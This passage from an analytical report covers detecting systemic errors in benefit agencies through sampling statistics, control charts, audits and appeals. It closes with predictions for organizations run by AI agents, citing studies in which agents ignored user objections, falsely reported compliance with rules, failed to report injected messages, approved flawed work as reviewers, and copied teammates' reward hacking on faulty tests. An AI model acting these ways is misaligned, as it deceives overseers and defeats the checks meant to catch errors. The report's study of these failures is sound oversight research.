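These studies also separate fraud from error less clearly than their titles suggest. The companies settled their lawsuits before any verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, so nobody proved they had meant to deceive. Dyck and colleagues accept that some of the cases may have been gross negligence or even simple mistakes.

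## How soon an organization's own checks could find an error

Most of the errors compared above were discovered because somebody complained, sued or asked a question. An organization can check for errors before that happens, because it holds all its own decisions and its staff can draw some at random and decide them again. If an error is common, they should find it within days, provided they can recognize a wrong decision.

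### The chance of drawing a wrong decision

Suppose a share *p* of decisions is wrong, and a reviewer draws *n* of them at random from a very large number. The chance that any one of them is right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In the first batch of MiDAS cases that Michigan rechecked, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Two files picked at random from that batch would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.07²) of including at least one false finding. Rarer errors need far larger samples. If a small fraction *p* of findings are wrong, it takes about 3/*p* files to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

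| Share of decisions wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance | Time at ten files a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 2% | 149 | 15 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly 6 years |

### Why one wrong file is not enough

A wrong decision in the sample does not by itself show a common fault. The two invented offices described earlier both had an error rate of 2%, so a sample of 149 files from either has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. The reviewer can tell the offices apart only by working out why the decision was wrong.

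Two wrong decisions with the same cause are better evidence of a systemic error than one, but waiting for the second takes time. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example but only an 80% chance of containing at least two. The Dutch agency UWV normally considered a wider correction only after finding the same kind of error twice, so it accepted this lower chance of detection. It is quicker to start from the first wrong file and search for other decisions that met the same conditions, such as weekly wages in the office with the faulty program.

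### Testing whether something has changed

Some processes are expected to get many cases wrong, so finding a few wrong ones is no surprise. For example, in the pilot of HMRC's travel-data match, 46% of the people HMRC investigated turned out to be eligible or were cleared by a payroll check. In the first rollout, the figure was 59%. It would have been useful for HMRC to know how many cases it needed to tell those two rates apart.

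The usual calculation fixes two risks. A 5% significance level means that, if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change one time in 20. A power of 80% means that, if the rate really has moved from 46% to 59%, the test will detect it four times in five. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, and the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.59 × 0.41) / (0.59 − 0.46)² ≈ 228.

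So about 230 cases from each stage would be enough. Since the pilot had already supplied more than 4,000, the rollout would have needed only about 120. Smaller changes take many more cases to detect, and a difference half as large, 6.5 percentage points, would require more than 900 in each group.

The formula assumes that both groups are random samples, that the cases are independent and that staff decide eligibility in the same way each time. HMRC did not meet the last condition, because the rollout's checks were more lenient than the pilot's, as the National Audit Office warned. A significant difference between the groups could therefore have come from the change in checks. The test also requires finished cases. HMRC was opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August 2025, so it had enough cases almost at once, but it would have had to settle every case in the sample promptly, not just the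 eligible ones that were quickest to clear.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

An organization that checks a figure every week needs a rule for deciding when a rise is more than chance. Suppose judges normally reverse an average of four of an agency's decisions a week. If the reversals are unrelated to one another, the weekly count typically differs from the average by about the square root of four, or two. A control chart plots the counts against a limit, usually set above the average by three times this variation. Here the limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, so a count of 11 or more triggers an alarm.

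In the invented run below, a fault doubles the average to eight from week 7.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

No week exceeds the limit, so the control chart gives no alarm. Four high weeks in a row are still suspicious, and a cumulative-sum chart can detect them because it carries a running total from week to week. The total starts at zero. Each week the agency adds the number of reversals and subtracts six, which is halfway between the normal average and the doubled average it wants to detect. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. In week 7 the total is 0 + 9 − 6 = 3, in week 8 it is 3 + 7 − 6 = 4, and in week 9 it is 4 + 8 − 6 = 6. If the agency has set the alarm at six, it learns of the problem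 in the third week.

With these settings, both charts raise a false alarm about once every seven years. When the average doubles, the control chart takes 5.4 weeks on average to respond and the cumulative sum takes 3.6.

Either chart can be set to signal an error sooner, but it will then give more false alarms. If nine reversals were enough to set off the control chart, the average wait would fall from 5.4 weeks to 2.5, but a false alarm would come every 47 weeks. An agency with 50 such charts would then get about one false alarm a week, and its staff might well stop investigating alarms.

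Charts of appeals also show errors late, because reversals come weeks or months after the decisions. The number of reversals rises if the agency decides more cases, so a rate is often better. A fault already present when the agency measured its normal average never triggers an alarm. Britain's State Pension errors, which built up over decades, could have stayed hidden this way.

### America's unemployment audits

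American states have rechecked random samples of their unemployment payments since 1988 and of their refusals since 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state audits 360 to 480 payments a year and 150 refusals of each of three kinds: those based on past earnings, on how the person lost the job, and on other conditions such as looking for work. Investigators gather the facts again from claimants, employers and others, decide the claim again, and record any error, who was responsible and where in the process it happened.

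Auditing refused unemployment claims is more demanding than rereading a file, but it is slow. A state normally samples three refusals of each kind a week. If a fault affected 5% of one kind, the state would need to sample 59 files of that kind for a 95% chance of including an affected one, which would take about 20 weeks. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), states are expected to finish 85% of these audits within 90 days, so the results might take another three months. Publication adds more delay, since the department generally posts its quarterly accuracy figures 120 days after the quarter ends.

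The underpayment figures also leave out people who were wrongly refused benefits and received nothing. In the year to June 2025, states overpaid 12.65% of unemployment benefits and underpaid only 0.50%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over the previous ten years were improper. A 1998 pilot study estimated that the benefits lost through wrongful refusals came to more than 3% of everything the states paid.

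### Errors hidden in an average

The same audits show how an average can hide a group with a much higher error rate. In 2023, about 11% of refusals based on past earnings were improper, but the rate was 56% among cases in which the state had reconsidered the worker's earnings without applying the alternative periods that some states allow, such as the most recent months. These cases made up 7% of the refusals but 36% of the improper ones. Without them, the national rate would have been about 8%.

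A high rate in one group is a reason to investigate that group, but it does not prove a single fault. O'Rourke suggests that these cases may be harder, for example because an employer failed to report someone's wages. The figures for individual states are also uncertain. For example, California's rate of 81% for another group was based on 12 cases.

California's audits point more clearly to a common cause. Investigators found an error in 97% of the state's refusals based on past earnings, although only 26% of the refusals were improper. In most of the others, the state had mishandled the check of alternative periods, but the worker would not have qualified anyway. Reviewers who counted only wrong outcomes would have missed how widespread the failure was.

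Stratified sampling, which takes files from each group separately, makes errors in small groups easier to find. Suppose a benefit has 100 kinds of claimant, the rarest kind accounts for one decision in 1,000, and a fault makes half of that kind's decisions wrong. A random sample of 500 files has a 22% chance of including at least one of those wrong decisions. Taking five files from each kind, also 500 in total, raises the chance to 97%. To estimate the overall error rate, the agency then has to weight the results by the size of each group.

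Ordinary mistakes still make systemic errors harder to identify. If 2% of all other decisions are wrong, about ten of the groups will contain a wrong file by chance. Reviewers can draw more files from those ten, which takes much less work than drawing more from every group.

Somebody also has to choose the right groups. The branches in the program's rules are a sensible place to start, because a coding fault often affects everyone whose case follows one branch. But New Zealand's ministry would have had to think of pensioners who received both a heating payment and other assistance, a combination that the people who prepared the law had overlooked.

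### When the reviewers share the mistake

All these calculations assume that a reviewer who draws a wrong decision will recognize it. If the reviewer recognizes it only with probability *d*, the chance of finding an error becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*, which is zero when *d* is zero, however many files are read. With a 93% error rate and a reviewer who notices one wrong decision in 100, a 95% chance of finding an error requires 321 files instead of two.

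For a specification error, *d* may well be close to zero, because reviewers who apply the same rule as the software will record its wrong answers as correct. Missing data has the same effect. A reviewer who saw only the incomplete files that MiDAS used could easily have agreed with its decisions, whereas one who called the claimant or the employer might have learned the truth in minutes.

The check therefore needs evidence from outside the system, which can sometimes be another record. HMRC later checked payroll records and cleared 22% of the people whose payments it had suspended. If the August cases were similar, checking 20 of them against payroll would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one person who apparently still worked in Britain. A claimant's own account is also outside evidence, although it may be mistaken or dishonest.

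If the error is in the rule itself, reviewers have to consider the rule's purpose. In New Zealand, they would have had to ask whether Parliament intended pensioners to lose a heating payment for missing a form about something else.

Even the American audits only partly meet this standard. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the claimant in 19% of audited payments or in 56% of audited refusals based on past earnings. They also judge errors by state law and the state's official written policies. If a policy is unlawful, an audit that follows it could pass every decision made under it.

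### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The strongest evidence on internal review comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges hear appeals from veterans refused disability compensation and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. When the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

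Because the choice was random, the reviewed cases should have differed from the others only in having been reviewed. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often the courts reversed the Board. A large effect was unlikely because review could help only in cases where the team found an error, but the study was big enough to measure small effects.

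The researchers concluded from internal records that the programme's design probably made it ineffective. The team had to both correct errors and measure the Board's accuracy, and these aims conflicted, presumably because every error it recorded made the Board look less accurate. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020) argue that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. Ames had headed the Board's quality review office.

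The Board's published accuracy remained high, at 91.9% in 2022 for cases under its newer appeals procedure, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a statement by the US Congress's audit office. But from 2019 to 2022, the court above the Board sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. If veterans appealed 5,000 of 100,000 decisions and the court returned 4,000, it would have returned only 4% of all decisions. The two bodies also looked for different things. The Board's reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", while about three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations. A poorly explained decision may still have the right outcome, and the Board pointed out that the court rarely reversed its decisions outright.

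More seriously, the Board learned little from either source. GAO found that it did not track whether judges corrected the errors reviewers had reported. It also had not fully analysed the causes of the most common errors or checked whether judges shared a misunderstanding of the law. The Board disagreed with GAO's recommendation to study the consistency of its decisions, although such a study could have revealed a systemic error.

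Appeals cannot replace random review, because the people who appeal are not typical. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, note that being detained affects whether an immigrant appeals, however bad the decision was. In its own document of the same title, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends combining methods such as random samples, peer review and targeted checks.

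### What faster discovery is worth

Reviewing more decisions shortens the time an error lasts, but each additional review shortens it by less than the one before. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a day, and once in ten years a fault begins that causes wrong decisions for 1% of people, or ten a day. Each review costs £50, the reviewers recognize the fault when they see it, and the agency stops and repairs it at once. The table shows the results if the reviewers find the fault at the point when their chance of having found it reaches 95%.

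| Files reviewed a day | Days until discovery | People affected | Person-days without payment | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 | £547,500 |
| 6 | 50 | 500 | 12,500 | £1,095,000 |
| 12 | 25 | 250 | 3,125 | £2,190,000 |

Checking six files a day instead of three costs about £15 for each person-day it saves. That is probably worth paying if people are losing their whole income, but harder to justify if they are losing only a small heating supplement. Going from six files to 12 costs about £117 for each person-day saved.

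Reviewing files just after a change is cheaper than reviewing more files every day. If the agency reads 300 files in the first week after each change to its rules or software, it spends £15,000 each time and would probably find a new 1% fault after it had affected about 70 people. Reading three files a day for ten years would cost as much as 36 of these reviews. The agency still needs some routine sampling, because a fault can start without anyone knowing that something has changed, as HMRC found with the period its travel data covered.

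The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that AI tools could let agencies evaluate all their decisions continuously instead of a small sample. Rare errors would then no longer be missed because they fell outside the sample, but a tool that applied the same mistaken rule as the original system would approve all the errors that rule caused.

An organization can also limit the harm by starting slowly. When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every one. At that rate, a fault that wrongly selected half the families would have affected about 100 of them in four weeks, compared with more than 10,000 at the peak rate of October 2025. Starting slowly delays savings, but the failed first rollout delayed them too. HMRC had assumed the scheme would save £128 million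 in 2025–26, but estimated only £60 million from the first rollout because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

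## What the record predicts for organizations run by AI systems

Many of the people who found past errors did so during ordinary work, such as hearing an appeal, answering a query or checking a sample of files. AI agents could take over much of this work. These are programs, built on language models, that can open files, use other software and send messages. In a benefit agency run this way, agents would decide claims, review one another's decisions and answer complaints, while a few people set policy and read summaries. None of the twelve errors compared earlier came from such an agency, so all the predictions below are extrapolations. Some are based on the record of past errors, some on experiments on models, and the rest are conjecture.

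The closest thing to a direct record covers a single AI system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures in the system that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly reported no problem. In one, a model treated an error page as news and wrote a fluent report about a crisis that had not happened. A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures. In a benefit agency, that reader is usually the claimant. Wu re-examined 15 of the failures and found that the system's standing checks had prevented none of them, although they could now block a repeat of 87%.

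### Claimants, lawyers and judges

Judging from the record, people will still complain when a payment stops, but few will complain when an error pays them too much. AI agents could also answer every call, which Michigan's unemployment line did not, and count the complaints about each rule. With such counts, New Zealand's ministry might have noticed a cluster of stopped winter payments within days.

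But an agent could also repeat the ministry's reply that the system was working as the law required, and quote the relevant section of the act. A claimant may find this convincing and give up. This is conjecture, though agents do sometimes ignore objections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents, and in 152 of them nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. Among incidents with less autonomous agents, attempts to stop or correct the agent failed in 42, and in 25 of these the agent carried on or went further despite the user's objection. A safer design would send clusters of similar complaints to somebody who can change the rule, not back to the agent that applied it.

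Appeals worked in Michigan and Australia because somebody outside the agency asked whether the evidence proved the debt. The record suggests that appeals will keep working as long as the tribunal reaches its own view, and the tribunal may not need a human judge to do that. *Judge AI* (2026) compares the language model GPT with judges who had considered the same appeal in an earlier experiment. About 10% of the judges made the one kind of legal error that the study counted, and GPT did not make it.

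If the tribunal used the agency's own model, however, it might repeat the agency's mistake, and the appeal would seem to confirm the decision. An agency could also use a model to predict which appeals it would lose, and settle those before anyone ruled on the cause of the error. Both possibilities are conjecture, but the department behind Robodebt kept its defeats private by not appealing them.

### Ombudsmen, auditors and reporters

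Ombudsmen and auditors have relied on officials to explain what happened, while reporters have relied on insiders willing to talk, as they did at Cigna and UnitedHealth. An insurer run by AI agents would have few former employees, so leaks would probably reveal less. An agent could write to a newspaper, but organizations have good reasons to stop their agents from sending confidential files to strangers.

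Legal access to the organization's logs would have to replace leaks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. Every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders who examine AI products often lack. The paper also warns that auditors lose independence when the company they examine chooses and pays them. With a complete log, an ombudsman would depend less on honest officials than Australia's did during Robodebt. But someone would still have to search for the right thing, as the repeated failures to find the Palmen memo showed.

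### What staff did, and whether agents would do it

Insiders probably diagnosed the error in seven of the nine cases that have evidence on who diagnosed it, so losing staff could matter more than any other change. An agent that replaced someone like Palmen or UWV's controllers would have to notice that something was wrong, question a rule that the system was applying correctly, and tell somebody who would listen.

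AI agents often don't mention problems that nobody has asked them to report. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026), Guey, Jahangir and colleagues gave four agents simulated office tasks, such as checking a reservation. Some of the pages the agents had to read contained a message telling another AI to do something harmful, such as cancel the booking and hide the change. When the message was in plain English, the agents told their user about a message for another AI in only 16 of 128 sessions, or 36 on a broader count. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accounted for 29 of those 36. In some sessions, an agent evidently understood the message but did not mention it.

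Adding one sentence that asked the assistants to report messages meant for other AI agents raised the count from 16 to 127. An organization can therefore easily get assistants to report a problem when it knows what to ask about, but nobody knows what to ask about before a systemic error is diagnosed. The study did not test a general request to report anything odd.

Organizations also cannot always trust what agents report about their own work. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examines the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. These samples are small, but the gap suggests that an organization's knowledge of its own errors may depend on which model it uses.

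AI agents have one clear advantage over employees, since they have no career to lose by reporting errors. An agency can order all its agents to report suspected errors or to keep quiet about them, and if it orders silence, it may have nobody left who would disobey. How agencies would use this power can only be guessed.

### Doubting a rule that the system follows correctly

Finding a specification error takes a reviewer who asks whether the rule is right. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this in simulated workdays, where an agent holds a job among colleagues played by other models. In one task, the agent schedules television programmes and must not offer an advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. The best agent tested made the offer too early in two runs out of three.

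Five leading models then read 446 of these workdays and judged, without a checklist, whether the agent had handled them well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed workdays. When a model approved a workday that contained a mistake, it left the mistake out of its explanation 47% of the time, and another 39% of the time it described the act and called it right. In the television task, the models approved both bad workdays every time, and more than half of their explanations mentioned the early offer and defended it. New Zealand's ministry made the same kind of mistake about the winter payments.

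The models did much better when people had written down what to check. Given such a list, a cheaper model matched the human reviewers' agreed verdict on 97.8% of the checks. So models may be good at applying a standard but poor at detecting that it is missing or wrong.

A model may also recognize that a rule is bad and still enforce it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or wrongly applied. The models declined 75% of the requests, although they discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases. Declining isn't always a fault, because an adjudicator who thinks a rule is unlawful should report it rather than secretly break it. The study didn't test whether models would report the rules. Together with the record, these experiments support the prediction that agents will catch execution errors far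 more reliably than specification errors.

An agent that does see the problem must also persuade the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups built on the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, but those built on its other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The relevant knowledge was also divided in New Zealand's ministry, so a single agent that could read everything might have helped.

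### When the reviewer repeats the decider's mistake

Correlated failures, which occur together because they share a cause, make a second opinion much less useful than it seems. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 of them are wrong. A reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the decider's, and who misses a fifth of the wrong decisions, lets 1,000 through. A reviewer that would have made 60% of the same errors itself approves those 3,000, and if it also misses a fifth of the other 2,000, it lets 3,400 through. Adding another independent reviewer of the same quality would cut the 1,000 to 200, but adding a copy of the reviewer that shares the errors would not catch any of the 3,000.

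*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. The study used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. In the first set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. This 60% is a different measure from the 60% in the example because it leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

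When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies gave the same answer to almost every question both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Buying models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

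*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what is expected by chance. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and err independently, will agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, the simplest version of the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence and whether two wrong answers match.

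Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, for example, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company as 67% correct. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made mistakes that were more alike. The researchers note that they have not shown that similarity causes the bias, and they could compare mistakes only on multiple-choice questions.

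Later work shows how much an agency might gain by choosing a different kind of model as its reviewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

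With one method of reading the models' internal signals, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Suppose a decider and a reviewer each err on 5% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of cases, compared with 2.0% at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.5% at 0.26. A reviewer from the same family would repeat 39% of the decider's errors, and one from a different family would repeat 30%, compared with 5% for an independent reviewer.

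In their own tests, mixing model families made almost no difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the signals, mixing families raised the rate slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates explained about half of these shared errors, so a more accurate reviewer may be more useful than one from a different family.

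Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

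Those human figures are also well below nine. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as Dutch officials and judges did for years over the childcare benefit. Stronger models make errors that are more alike, but they also make fewer of them, so the number of wrong decisions that go unnoticed could still fall.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad practices from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report that the test was faulty. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the test expected.

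When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. Warnings worked best when they came early. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not mark the earlier cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it did. Behavior also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

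An agent that cheats breaks a rule it has been given and leaves evidence, such as code tailored to one test. In an unintended systemic error, the agents may follow every instruction and leave nothing that looks like misconduct, so a search for cheating would find nothing. An organization also can't forbid such an error in advance, as it can with cheating, if nobody has recognized it as a mistake.

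The faulty test in these experiments, however, was an unintended error. An agent that reported it helped to expose the fault, while one that cheated hid the fault by making the test pass. Agents in a benefit agency might similarly adjust a claimant's figures to satisfy a faulty validation check, and the agency's statistics would then not reveal the fault. Honest mistakes might also spread if agents treat earlier decisions as precedents. Both possibilities are conjecture, because Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

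### Why AI-run organizations might find errors sooner

Agents can reread every decision, so they can find a fault quickly even if they miss most of the errors they read. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a day, a fault makes ten of them wrong, and reviewers recognize only one in 20 of the wrong decisions they read. A reviewer who read three decisions a day would need about five and a half years to have a 95% chance of recognizing at least one error. An agent that read all 1,000 each day would need six days.

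This works only if the reviewer does not itself accept the mistaken rule. False alarms are also a problem. If the agent also objected to 2% of correct decisions, it would raise about 20 unfounded objections a day and only one sound objection every two days. The agency would have to group the objections by cause before anyone could see the pattern.

Some shared mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. An agency could similarly ask its models whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit and, separately, whether the claimant is not. However, the method misses consistent mistakes, which are the kind a wrong rule usually produces.

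Complete logs should help most with fixing wrong decisions, which poor records hampered in New Zealand's review backlog and Britain's pension corrections. If an agency has kept the facts and the version of the rule behind each decision, AI agents could quickly redo all the affected decisions. This prediction is partly conjecture, since it assumes that the agency keeps usable logs and that the corrected rule is right.

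Claimants would have AI tools as well. In the hypothetical office that converted weekly wages wrongly, a claimant could show the notice to a chatbot and ask whether the monthly income was correct. A chatbot would have helped a Wells Fargo borrower much less, because the borrower never saw the incorrect fees. These tools will therefore help most where the law makes organizations show the figures they used. They could also produce many mistaken complaints, which might make the valid ones harder to find.

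Lawyers, auditors and reporters could look for patterns across thousands of decisions if they had access to them. Greece requires public bodies to publish their administrative decisions on the Diavgeia website, which holds more than 71 million. They cover matters such as purchases, budgets and appointments. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, turned about a million of these decisions into searchable text and built a system to answer questions about them. An agency would have to remove personal details before publishing benefit decisions in the same way, but outsiders could then find a fault shared by many decisions without waiting for the people it harmed to find each other.

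### When many organizations use one model

Most of the errors found fastest in the earlier comparison could be shown wrong by comparison with an outside record, such as lenders' earlier scores from Equifax. If most lenders in a market used the same model, an applicant wrongly refused by one would probably be refused by the others, which would make the first refusal look correct.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 tested, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have chosen the same people. Some of those applicants were unsuitable, so not all the refusals were mistakes. In another simulation,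 where each firm could hire only one person, sharing a model helped applicants who found work to get jobs they preferred.

Sharing a model could also help organizations find errors sooner. A fault in a shared model can produce many more wrong decisions a month, and past errors that did so were generally found sooner. Once one organization had diagnosed the fault, the others could check for it immediately. Whether this would outweigh the disadvantages of sharing a model is conjecture. Organizations could keep a basis for comparison by having people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer, or by running an older system alongside the new one.

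### Predictions that could be proved wrong

Agencies could test some of these ideas without waiting for real errors, by planting known faults in a copy of their system and recording which ones the agents report. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen so that the predictions could be proved wrong.

| Prediction | Basis | Proved wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agents will catch at least twice as large a share of planted execution errors as of planted specification errors, unless somebody tells them what the rule is for | Record and experiments | The share is less than twice as large |
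| When two models from different developers each err on about 5% of yes-or-no cases, the reviewer will repeat at least 20% of the decider's errors | Experiments | It repeats fewer than 20% |
| Outsiders will send the first signal in at least seven of the first ten systemic errors that official inquiries document in agencies where agents both decide and review | Record | Agents or employees send it in four or more |
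| Claimants' complaints will bring to light at most one in five of the errors that overpay people | Record | They reveal more than one in five |
| Agencies with complete logs will usually identify nine in ten of the people affected within 30 days of diagnosis | Partly conjecture | Half or more of them take longer |
| An error in a model that most lenders in a market share will take at least twice as long to diagnose as a similar error at a single lender | Conjecture | It takes less than twice as long |
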